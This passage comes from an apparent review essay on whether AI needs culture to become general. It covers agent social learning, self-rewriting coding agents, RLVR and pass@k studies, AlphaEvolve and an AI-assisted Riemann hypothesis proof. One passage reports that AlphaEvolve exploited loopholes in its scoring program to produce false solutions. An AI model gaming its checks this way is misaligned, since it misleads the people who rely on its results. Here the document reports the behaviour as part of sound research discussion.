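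Perception poses a similar problem. An animal that can tell apart *n* sights or sounds, and attends to the last *d* of them in order, may have to learn what to do in *n*ᵈ situations. With 20 sounds, that is 20 situations if it notices only the latest sound, and 8,000 if it notices the last three. Lind and Jon-And suggest that having so many situations to learn may have kept animals from evolving language.

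Their theory is about animals, but a machine that started from nothing would face the same multiplication. It would, however, have more time and computing power. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths considers this difference in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*. He derives the main features of human intelligence from three limits: short lives, small brains and the inability to copy thoughts from one brain to another.

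A person has less than a million hours to learn. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens of text. Griffiths calculates that someone speaking without a break would need more than 5,000 years to produce that much. People must therefore learn from far fewer examples, which requires a strong inductive bias.

People also can't add computing power to their brains, so they break problems into manageable parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and have intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Researchers have used computers to show that 20 moves are always enough. The shorter solutions have little structure that a person could learn, but a machine with enough computing power doesn't need intermediate goals.

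Culture compensates for both of these limits by combining the efforts of many people over many lifetimes, but the third limit makes it slow. When people die, any knowledge they have not taught to others is lost. Machines can send data directly to one another, and developers can train one system on experience that many machines collect at once. Griffiths therefore sees no reason why AI should need teaching or language in the way people do. He makes an exception for machines that face human limits, such as those that must learn from scarce data in cosmology or adapt quickly to a new user.

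Copying passes on solutions without finding new ones. In Henrich's formula for the change in a population's skill, Δ*z* = −α + β(ε + ln *N*), exact copying makes α zero because nothing is lost. It also makes β zero because the copies do not differ from each other, so skill stays the same whether there are ten copies or ten million.

Now suppose the copies learn different things from different experiences. β is then above zero while α stays close to zero, and the critical population falls to e^(−0.577), or about 0.56. Even one learner per generation would be enough for skill to improve, whereas people need hundreds or thousands to maintain a difficult skill. This assumes, as Henrich's model does, that learners occasionally make large improvements. A machine can also return to an earlier version whenever a change makes it worse, which people can't do.

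Copying is less useful between machines of different designs. Engineers can often merge two neural networks by averaging their parameters if both started as copies of the same network. Networks that developed separately usually store information in different ways, so averaging their parameters produces a useless network. One network then has to learn from the other's outputs. Machines different enough to benefit from each other's knowledge may therefore need a form of social learning.

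### Machines that learn from each other

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines transmit or generate. Several groups have tried to produce it. The simplest step is to get a machine to learn by watching.

In 2023 Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in a simulated landscape to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. The order changed with each task, and only an expert in the same landscape knew it. The agents received rewards for visiting the spheres in the right order but none for copying the expert. They learned to follow the expert, and because the expert sometimes disappeared partway through a task during training, they also learned to remember the route. Afterwards they could learn a route in an unfamiliar landscape from a single demonstration. The expert could even be a human player, although no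 human had taken part in their training.

These agents could only be as good as their expert. In 2024 Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested whether a series of agents could do better. In one task, agents had to discover by trial and error the order in which to visit several goals. Each generation could watch the previous one for some of the time, then had to act alone. After several generations, the agents outperformed a single agent with the same total experience.

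This worked only if the agents balanced copying with exploring. Those trained with a nearly perfect demonstrator relied on it too much and stopped trying things for themselves. Agents trained with a demonstrator that made some mistakes learned to copy what worked and look for improvements elsewhere.

Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) had up to 200 language-model agents play a naming game in pairs. Both players chose a name from a list and scored points if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only a few of its own recent games, yet the whole population settled on the same name. A shared convention is part of culture, but this one did not make the agents better at solving problems.

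Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to cumulative culture with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite copies of their own programs. The system tests each new agent on programming tasks and keeps the working ones in an archive, so that later agents can build on any of them. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. When the system kept only the latest version, it improved much less. The agents accumulated better tools and working methods, such as more precise ways of editing files, while their underlying language model stayed the same.

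*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that such populations might matter because AI is now limited less by its ability to absorb data than by the supply of new data. An algorithm that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. A single agent in a small, unchanging world soon repeats the same actions and has nothing new to learn from. Other agents keep changing the situation, and each innovation can create an opportunity for another.

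But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues judged that the multi-agent systems of the time still failed to keep innovating in this way. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up choosing among a small set of strategies. Imitation can also undermine invention. If inventing is hard and copying is easy, most agents will copy, leaving fewer inventions to copy.

In *Time Without Death*, Liu (2026) argues that human culture also depends on the permanent loss of knowledge when people die, and that machines lack this loss. In Liu's simulations, agents learned a skill and could record what they knew in a shared store. In one population, when an agent died, its successor received a direct copy of its skill. In another, the skill was lost, and the successor could learn only from the store. Agents in the two populations became about equally skilled, scoring 0.93 and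 0.92. Liu then gave the stores to newcomers who knew nothing. Newcomers scored 0.93 with the store from the population that lost skills, but only 0.50, no better than chance, with the store from the copying population.

As Liu acknowledges, the set-up guaranteed this contrast because the copying agents never had to record anything. When Liu made recording a habit that could evolve but carried a penalty, the loss of knowledge at death was in most cases not enough to make recording spread. Newcomers could usually relearn the skill on their own, so the records gave them little advantage.

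An empty store is also a problem only when a newcomer can't copy the other agents, perhaps because it has a different design. Liu suggests a subtler drawback to copying. A copy inherits its predecessor's habits along with its knowledge, whereas a human child has to start again, which gives each generation a chance to do things differently.

Another of Liu's results is a reason for caution about experiments with language models. Liu had a leading model play a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. The model turned to betrayal towards the end, as game theory predicts. When Liu removed the game's name and gave the actions neutral labels, this effect disappeared. The test had only three repetitions, but it suggests that the model had recognised a famous game from its training data. Behaviour that looks like a new machine culture may therefore be partly copied from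 human culture.

These experiments show that machines can learn from each other and improve over generations. The agents that started without human knowledge solved only small puzzles, and those that did useful work relied on a language model that had learned from people.

### What a machine would need from a culture

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) comes close to concluding that AGI is impossible. Bakshi lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and argues that progress on one does not bring progress on the others. Some are collective, such as the need for institutions and for ways to pass knowledge on. Bakshi concludes that larger models and more computing power will not be enough to produce AGI.

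But a machine does not have to create everything it depends on. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire skills in any domain, given enough time and information. People come closest to meeting that definition, but only because other people raised them, taught them and wrote things down. Needing the same help doesn't disqualify a machine unless it also disqualifies people. Machines can use the institutions and records that people have already created. The other constraints on Bakshi's list, such as connecting words to the things they stand for, need separate arguments.

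The second conclusion, that a lone AGI would be weaker than expected, is better supported. *Limits to Learning*, a post on an online forum, argues that a mind can't go far beyond the data available to it, however intelligent it is. AlphaGo Zero was an exception because playing against itself gave it unlimited data, which the real world does not provide. The post offers a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Many people would choose the papers. That choice shows how valuable discoveries are to people who inherit them, but not how to make them, because other researchers would have to write the papers first.

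The post also claims that individual humans are hardly more intelligent than chimpanzees. The comparisons of learning speed contradict this, but the post's point about data doesn't depend on it. How much a machine loses by working alone varies with the problem. It loses nothing in Go, but in medicine it would have to repeat centuries of observations and trials, many of which take years however fast the machine is.

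The third conclusion, that AGI needs a culture, is plausible if AGI must be achievable with realistic resources. A machine with unlimited time could in principle rediscover everything for itself, but inheriting human knowledge lets a machine skip most of the search, and no developer has a reason to give up that advantage.

But written records do not contain the whole of a culture. A machine that had read everything about the Netsilik would know that they built houses of snow and sewed clothes from caribou skin, but it might not know how the right snow feels under a knife or how tight to pull a stitch. Amundsen learned such things by watching people and practising beside them. A machine would need demonstrations too, or a body and enough time to learn by trial and error.

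## Whether machine learning only reuses what people have found

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so premise 4 of the argument, that machine learning draws on inherited solutions, is true of them. But people draw on inherited solutions too, so for premise 4 to count against machines in particular, it has to mean that machine learning can only reuse what people have found.

### Anthropogenic debt

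Roitblat comes close to this stronger claim. He uses the term "anthropogenic debt" to mean that models depend on people for all the hard parts of a problem. The machine only performs gradient descent, which he considers a simple computation.

Roitblat relies on Herbert Simon's idea of a well-structured problem, which has a definite test for solutions, a known set of possible states and a known set of moves. Chess fits this description. Climate change doesn't, because people disagree about whether to remove carbon from the air, emit less of it or build flood barriers, and they can't be sure afterwards that they chose well. Roitblat argues that AI handles such problems only after a person has turned them into well-structured ones, and that a general intelligence would have to do this for itself.

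One of Roitblat's examples is a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, who compared a language model's diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could use the same model. The researchers called the model's performance "standalone", but they had spent a long time refining its prompt, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the difference in intelligence came from the people who wrote the model's prompt. The example shows how easily people overlook a human contribution, but not that the model contributed little, since a general prompt doesn't contain each patient's diagnosis.

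His list of seventeen human contributions and one machine contribution has a similar weakness, because it counts the contributions without measuring how much each one does. Gradient descent follows a short rule, as natural selection does, but applying that rule to a large model produces billions of numbers that nobody chose. The model's designers have to run tests to find out what it can do.

Roitblat also compares solving an insight problem to looking for a diamond in a dark room. Someone who gropes along the floor may eventually think of looking for the light switch instead. He says a model can change its approach like this only if its designers built in both approaches. The ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against this, because players aren't told the rules or goals, and the best models of late 2026 worked out both in most of the games. But people designed those games to be solvable, and framing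 a problem like climate change is much harder.

He is also right that a model may pass a test using a method that works only on that test, so passing alone doesn't show how the model did it. Similarly, we can't tell whether a model copied its answer just from knowing that it learned from human text.

### Models as a kind of library

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but nobody thinks the price is intelligent. A large model similarly summarises an enormous body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really getting help from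 thousands of earlier applicants and from the workers who rated the model's answers.

Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, is blunter on his blog, where he describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (CRS, 2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* repeats the group's view that it is a "category error" to expect such models to become agents with their own motives.

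According to Farrell and colleagues, an intelligent agent acts on a changing world, builds new models of it, revises them as evidence comes in and sets itself new goals. They don't believe large models will gain these abilities by getting bigger, but they see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have them, since human brains do. They also suggest that large models could reveal connections between fields that no person has noticed. So on their view a cultural technology can produce something new, much as a library catalogue can lead a reader to two books that nobody has compared.

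The comparison to a library suits a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It suits a model trained on its own attempts less well. Such a model can get better at algebra by doing exercises, because its training uses information that isn't in the text, namely whether each attempt worked.

### Unusual tools and unfamiliar machines

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) had already tested this idea in *Imitation versus Innovation*. They reasoned that if models only pass on what people have written, the models should know which objects go together but struggle to find new uses for them. One question was how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices were a coffee lid, which goes with coffee but doesn't help; a plant pot, which does help; and a succulent. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%. The language models matched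 objects that go together almost as well as people did, but they were worse at choosing the useful one. GPT-4 later scored 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%.

The second test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when a certain block or combination of blocks is on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. Language models given a written record of the children's experiments had trouble drawing the right conclusions. Since both the machine and the word "blicket" were invented, the models could not rely on having read about them.

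Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new tool questions so that no model could have seen the answers. They made the questions harder by adding a second tempting but useless object. One question asked how to hammer in a nail without a hammer, and the right answer was a saucepan. When the prompt told GPT-4o to evaluate each object before choosing, it scored 85%, within a percentage point of the 100 adults who took the same test. Without that instruction, it scored at least 12 points lower than the adults. GPT-3.5 did far worse than both GPT-4o and the adults.

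Gjerde and colleagues also question how Yiu and colleagues interpreted the original scores. The children were further behind the adults than GPT-4 was behind the children, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate. The retest shows that learning mostly from text and images can be enough for this kind of innovation. It doesn't cover the blicket task, in which the children chose their own experiments. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a closer match for that task, and models now do well at them.

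### Counting attempts

A more direct test of what machine learning adds is to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This might teach the model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

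Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt usually looks unable to solve it. Over 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%.

In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers collect *n* attempts, count the number *c* that are right, and calculate

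pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. If one of four attempts is right and *k* is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong attempts, so the estimate is 50%. Putting *p* = 1/4 into the first formula would give 44%. Estimates made this way are too low on average because the formula is concave in *p*.

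### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The starting models for programming and pictures had already had some further training. The reward-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell.

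Training can make a model better in one respect and worse in another. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies at random, and before training it uses each for half of its attempts. Strategy A solves 80% of the problems and strategy B solves the other 20%. Training rewards A more often because A works more often, so the model ends up using A 90% of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
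|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 74% |
| 2 | 75% | 83% |
| 3 | 88% | 85% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 93% |

Training makes the model better with one or two attempts and worse with three or more, because it now rarely tries strategy B, and a fifth of the problems can be solved only with B.

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proved a general version of this result. In Liu's idealised model, training multiplies the weight of each strategy by *e*^(τ*f*), where *f* is the strategy's average success rate and τ is the amount of training, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If each strategy has some problems that only it can solve, any gain in first-attempt success makes the trained model less likely to solve at least one problem. If the losses fall on the hardest problems, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one.

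Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". But the proof assumes that training can only change the weights on a fixed list of strategies, and it doesn't show that real training works this way. A real model might learn to start with strategy A and switch to B when A fails, which would be a new strategy that solves every problem.

Yue and colleagues have further evidence that the reasoning was already in the base model. For two competition problems, they measured how predictable the reward-trained model's answers were to the base model. They were at least as predictable as most of the base model's own answers, so they were typical of what it writes. But this measure averages over all the tokens in an answer, and a right argument may differ from a wrong one in only a few places. The result therefore doesn't show how often the base model would get all of those places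 right in one attempt.

They also found that a model can gain new abilities from a teacher. As with people, learning from others was easier than discovering things alone. A small model that learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Some researchers replied that the reward training had been too short. In a 2025 study, *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for longer and reported new patterns of reasoning. They suggested that earlier experiments had stuck to one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. But they also acknowledged some loss in pass@k, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another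 reward-trained model, reported gains at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting advantage in programming.

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Guessing matters most in tests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once. The researchers therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. Another language model judged the reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its hardest decisions themselves.

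By this measure, the reward-trained model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data had been collected. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the reward training, which used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, didn't prepare the model for Minerva's physics problems.

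They also explain how a reward for right answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use unsound reasoning, which gives it 30% of the time. The average success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%. Sound attempts succeed more often than this average, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But training can only reinforce sound reasoning that the model already produces sometimes, so the calculation is compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim.

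Guessing can't fully explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests. They also read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems. On the AIME, it had one for five of six problems, but that sample is too small to outweigh Wen and colleagues' result.

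Rewarding a model for its answer also doesn't guarantee good reasoning, according to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). The paper tested whether a model's written steps could be checked and whether its answer depended on them. In a geometry task, reward training did tend to improve both.

### Gains hidden by losses

Several studies from 2026 suggest that reward training can add some abilities while removing others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems that it had solved became unsolvable. The total number of solvable problems therefore fell, which hid the gains.

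Luck could produce some of these changes. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts, and it could easily succeed in the next 256. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the same researchers trained a model only on problems where its latest eight attempts had all failed. Its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's score.

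They attribute the usual decline to spending most of the training on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied. In one run, training for 20 rounds instead of 5 raised first-attempt success on two difficult tests from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

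When Chen and colleagues concentrated training on the problems the model was failing, pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's score on all four of their tests. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three of the test's 30 questions. On the other tests, pass@256 rose by at most 0.4 points.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a training method that helps a model keep its ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving this ability, so a higher pass@k doesn't always mean that a model has discovered something. The study recommends measuring separately whether training preserves rare solutions, makes familiar ones more reliable or finds new ones.

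*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why finding new solutions is difficult. Common training methods compare each attempt's score with the average for its group. If all the attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail 85% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, the model will almost never have a success to learn from.

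Cai and colleagues got round this by giving the model a few worked solutions to problems at the limit of its ability and then returning to reward training. They repeated the process three times, using 20 problems each time. Average pass@256 across five starting models rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. But the new ideas came from a teacher, so the result shows that a model may need very little teaching without showing that it needs none.

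Evidence from models' internal representations favours the sceptics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reward training changed which outputs a model produced without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors.

The studies support a limited version of Yue and colleagues' claim. Ordinary reward training of small models mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and the models often lose some rare solutions. Training can also add a few new solutions, and more when researchers train the model on problems it keeps failing. Reward training is expensive, and Wen and colleagues note that most published work used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the far larger models and longer training that leading companies use.

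### What it means for an answer to be there already

Any ability can be described as "already in the base model" if the number of attempts is unlimited, because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small. With enough attempts, it would write a proof of any provable theorem, but so would a program that typed at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that their result matters because the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to be practical.

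It is therefore more useful to ask how much searching the training saves. Raising the chance of success from 2% to 90% reduces the average number of attempts from 50 to about one. That is convenient, but someone with the base model and an automatic check could have found the answer anyway. Raising the chance from one in 10³⁰ to 90% would make a practically impossible search easy, even though the base model had some chance of producing the answer in both cases.

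AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. If a player makes 100 moves in a game of Go and has about 200 options each time, the chance of playing one particular winning game at random is about one in 10²³⁰. The untrained program could already play like a champion in the sense that this chance was not zero, but its training still discovered something. Reward training can therefore go far beyond its starting point when it runs long enough and the feedback helps at every stage. The language-model experiments had far less training and far less of this feedback.

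### Recombination and discovery

When a model produces something new, it is hard to rule out that it only recombined what people had written. But most human inventions also combine existing ideas, so a sceptic who doesn't count recombination as discovery would have to conclude that people have discovered very little.

Recombining known ideas is also a search, and the search can be enormous. A thousand ideas form about 500,000 pairs but more than 10²³ sets of ten. Someone who finds the right ten has contributed a great deal, even if all ten were already published.

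A better test is to ask what a result required beyond its ingredients. The model may have remembered the solution from its training data, or changed a few details of a similar one. Researchers can check for both by using problems written after the data was collected, then changing them so that a memorised method would fail. If the model still succeeds, and there are too many possible combinations of the ingredients to try blindly, it must have some ability to tell which ones are promising. It may have learned that ability from people, but it is not just repeating their solutions.

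Human discovery also depends on what others have already found. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes research that maps scientific papers by content and uses the map to predict which discoveries separate scientists will make at almost the same time. If researchers can predict this from earlier publications, the existing literature must strongly influence what scientists discover next.

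### The same charge against an educated person

The idea of anthropogenic debt also applies to students, yet people do not take it as evidence that an educated person lacks general intelligence. Evolution supplied the design of the student's brain and its learning rules. Other people supplied the language, textbooks, exercises, marks and exam questions. By the method of Roitblat's list, the student only adjusts the connections between neurons.

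Yiu and colleagues make a fairer comparison. They note that a student who gives a right answer in a school exam may only remember the lesson, or may have knowledge they could use to predict or do something new. To find out which, an examiner has to set an unfamiliar problem. The same test works for a machine, regardless of how much help the machine or the student had beforehand.

The model has read far more than the student, so an examiner has to work harder to find a problem that is unfamiliar to it. Unlike the model, the student has spent years acting on the world, choosing goals and noticing mistakes. These differences could mean that the model lacks some part of general intelligence, but that is a claim about what the model can do, and the fact that it learned from other people doesn't establish it.

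### Depending on human data and going beyond it

A system can depend on human data and still do better than the people who produced it. Suppose three doctors each diagnose a disease correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 78% of the time. A model that learned from all three and gave the most common diagnosis would do better than any one of the doctors, even though it learned only from them. This works only when people make different mistakes. If all three doctors had learned the same false theory, the model would repeat it.

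A model can also combine knowledge that no single person has, since nobody has read more than a tiny part of its training data. And it can correct mistakes shared by everyone whose work it learned from when something outside the data, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or a laboratory experiment, shows whether an attempt worked.

Training on human data can also leave a model short of human ability. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that text records what people did but leaves out much of the thinking behind it, such as noticing that a plan isn't working. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions. They didn't check the positions with the chess library available to them, which could have caught these errors.

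Mineault and colleagues propose filling the gap with more human data, including recordings of people thinking aloud and measurements of brain activity. But they also suspect that training after the base stage has already recovered some of the missing abilities. Rewarding a model only when its work passes a check can teach it to check its own work, even if no one has written down how.

Human data gives a model its starting point. How far the model can get from there depends on the feedback available and how much computation the search takes, so experiments on small models can't show that larger ones are unable to make discoveries. A correct solution to a problem that people had tried and failed to solve would be much more direct evidence that larger models can make them.

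## Whether machines find what people had not

A correct answer to a question nobody had been able to answer can't be a copy of someone else's. By December 2026, AI systems had produced many such answers, mostly in mathematics. Some are stronger evidence than others against the claim that machine learning only reuses what people have found, depending on who posed the problem, what human knowledge the system started from, how the answer was checked and what was new about it.

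| Result | Who posed the problem | What the system started from | What checked the answer | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faster way to multiply small matrices (2025) | Researchers, following work from 1969 | Language models and a working search program | A scoring program | A method with 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
| The Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | A language model, published theorems and a mathematician's guidance | Proof-checking software | A proof |
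| VP ≠ VNP (November 2026) | Leslie Valiant, 1979 | Language models and published theorems | Proof-checking software | Two proofs and a new technique |
| A puzzle about accepting losses (2026) | Experimenters | A learning program with no human examples | Points in the puzzle | A strategy that one person in 600 found unaided |

### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for computer programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a second program that scores each version. Language models generate changes, and the scoring program tests them. The system stores the best versions and some unusual ones in a database, and includes a selection of them when it prompts the models for more changes. The method resembles natural selection, except that the changes are informed guesses rather than random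 mutations.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applied the system to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices. Volker Strassen reduced this to 49 in 1969, and AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs 48. Each of the 48 products has 16 coefficients for combining the entries of the first matrix, 16 for the second and 16 for adding the product to the answer, which makes 2,304 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁰⁹⁹ candidate methods, but checking one takes 4,096 equations.

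AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that looks for the coefficients by gradient descent, and rewrote that program until it searched better. This automates part of what Dembski called a "search for a search", although people supplied the starting program and the measure of success.

Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. But it depends heavily on the scoring program, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that it sometimes exploited loopholes in that program. If a condition had to hold everywhere but the program tested it only at certain points, AlphaEvolve could find a false solution that satisfied it at those points.

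A scoring program also can't establish that no better method exists. Used repeatedly on larger matrices, AlphaEvolve's method multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices in roughly *n*^2.793 steps, compared with *n*^2.807 for Strassen's. Mathematicians already knew of methods with much lower exponents, though these are impractical for matrices of ordinary size. According to Lowengrub (2026), in *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof*, a preprint that OpenAI released in November 2026 proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, which required an argument about every possible method.

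### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Riemann studied the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of *s*. He conjectured that, apart from some easily found zeros, the extended sum equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is very accurate. There are nearly 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

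On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that solves one of the Millennium Prize problems. He had found it with the company's language model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve one of these problems by the end of the year.

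The proof adapts an argument from a simpler version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Suppose a polynomial of degree *d* has a zero at each of *N* points, and each zero counts *m* times, as the zero of (*x* − 2)³ counts three times. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so *mN* ≤ *d*. There are therefore at most *d*/*m* points, and this limit gets tighter as *m* grows. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

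*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right analogy and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, it proposed about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand when *X* is a million.

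*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. Theta lifts and other tools from number theory put an upper limit on an error term calculated from the primes. The limit is only slightly above √*x*, and it holds throughout ranges such as a million to a billion, as far along the number line as desired.
2. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would make the error term grow like *x*^0.6 and exceed the limit. The same reasoning excludes every real part above 1/2.
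3. The function has a symmetry that pairs each zero on one side of 1/2 with a zero on the other side. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended, so volunteers compared the final theorem with a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had already vetted. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), they confirmed that the two matched and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. One checker finished in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

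A proof this long could hardly be trusted without such a check. If each line had one chance in a million of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about one in 24 million. Lean also shows which step failed, so a searcher can repair that step and keep the rest, just as someone opening a combination lock that clicks when each dial is right can solve one dial at a time.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) that Claude could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge, a talented mathematician, guided it for months, which Marcus says an AGI would not have needed. People rely on collaborators too, but Marcus is right that the proof is evidence only about what Alpöge and Claude could do together.

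*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Baiying Liu, 2026) follows a shorter arrangement of Alpöge's construction and proves a more general result, using only theorems that people had already published. The proof still runs to more than 500 pages. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas, and so far it seems to have needed only new connections.

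In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* (Zador), the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof draws on mathematics. He used software to sort the steps of five proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. Three of the other proofs were by people, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The sorting was rough because it relied on the names of files and theorems.

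Claude combined known ideas in a way that no person had. Zador compares its approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. The comparison fits how widely Claude searched but not how it chose what to try, because known ideas can be combined in far too many ways for a blind search.

### Permanents and circuits

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, less than four hours apart. VP and VNP are counterparts of P and NP for problems that involve only adding and multiplying.

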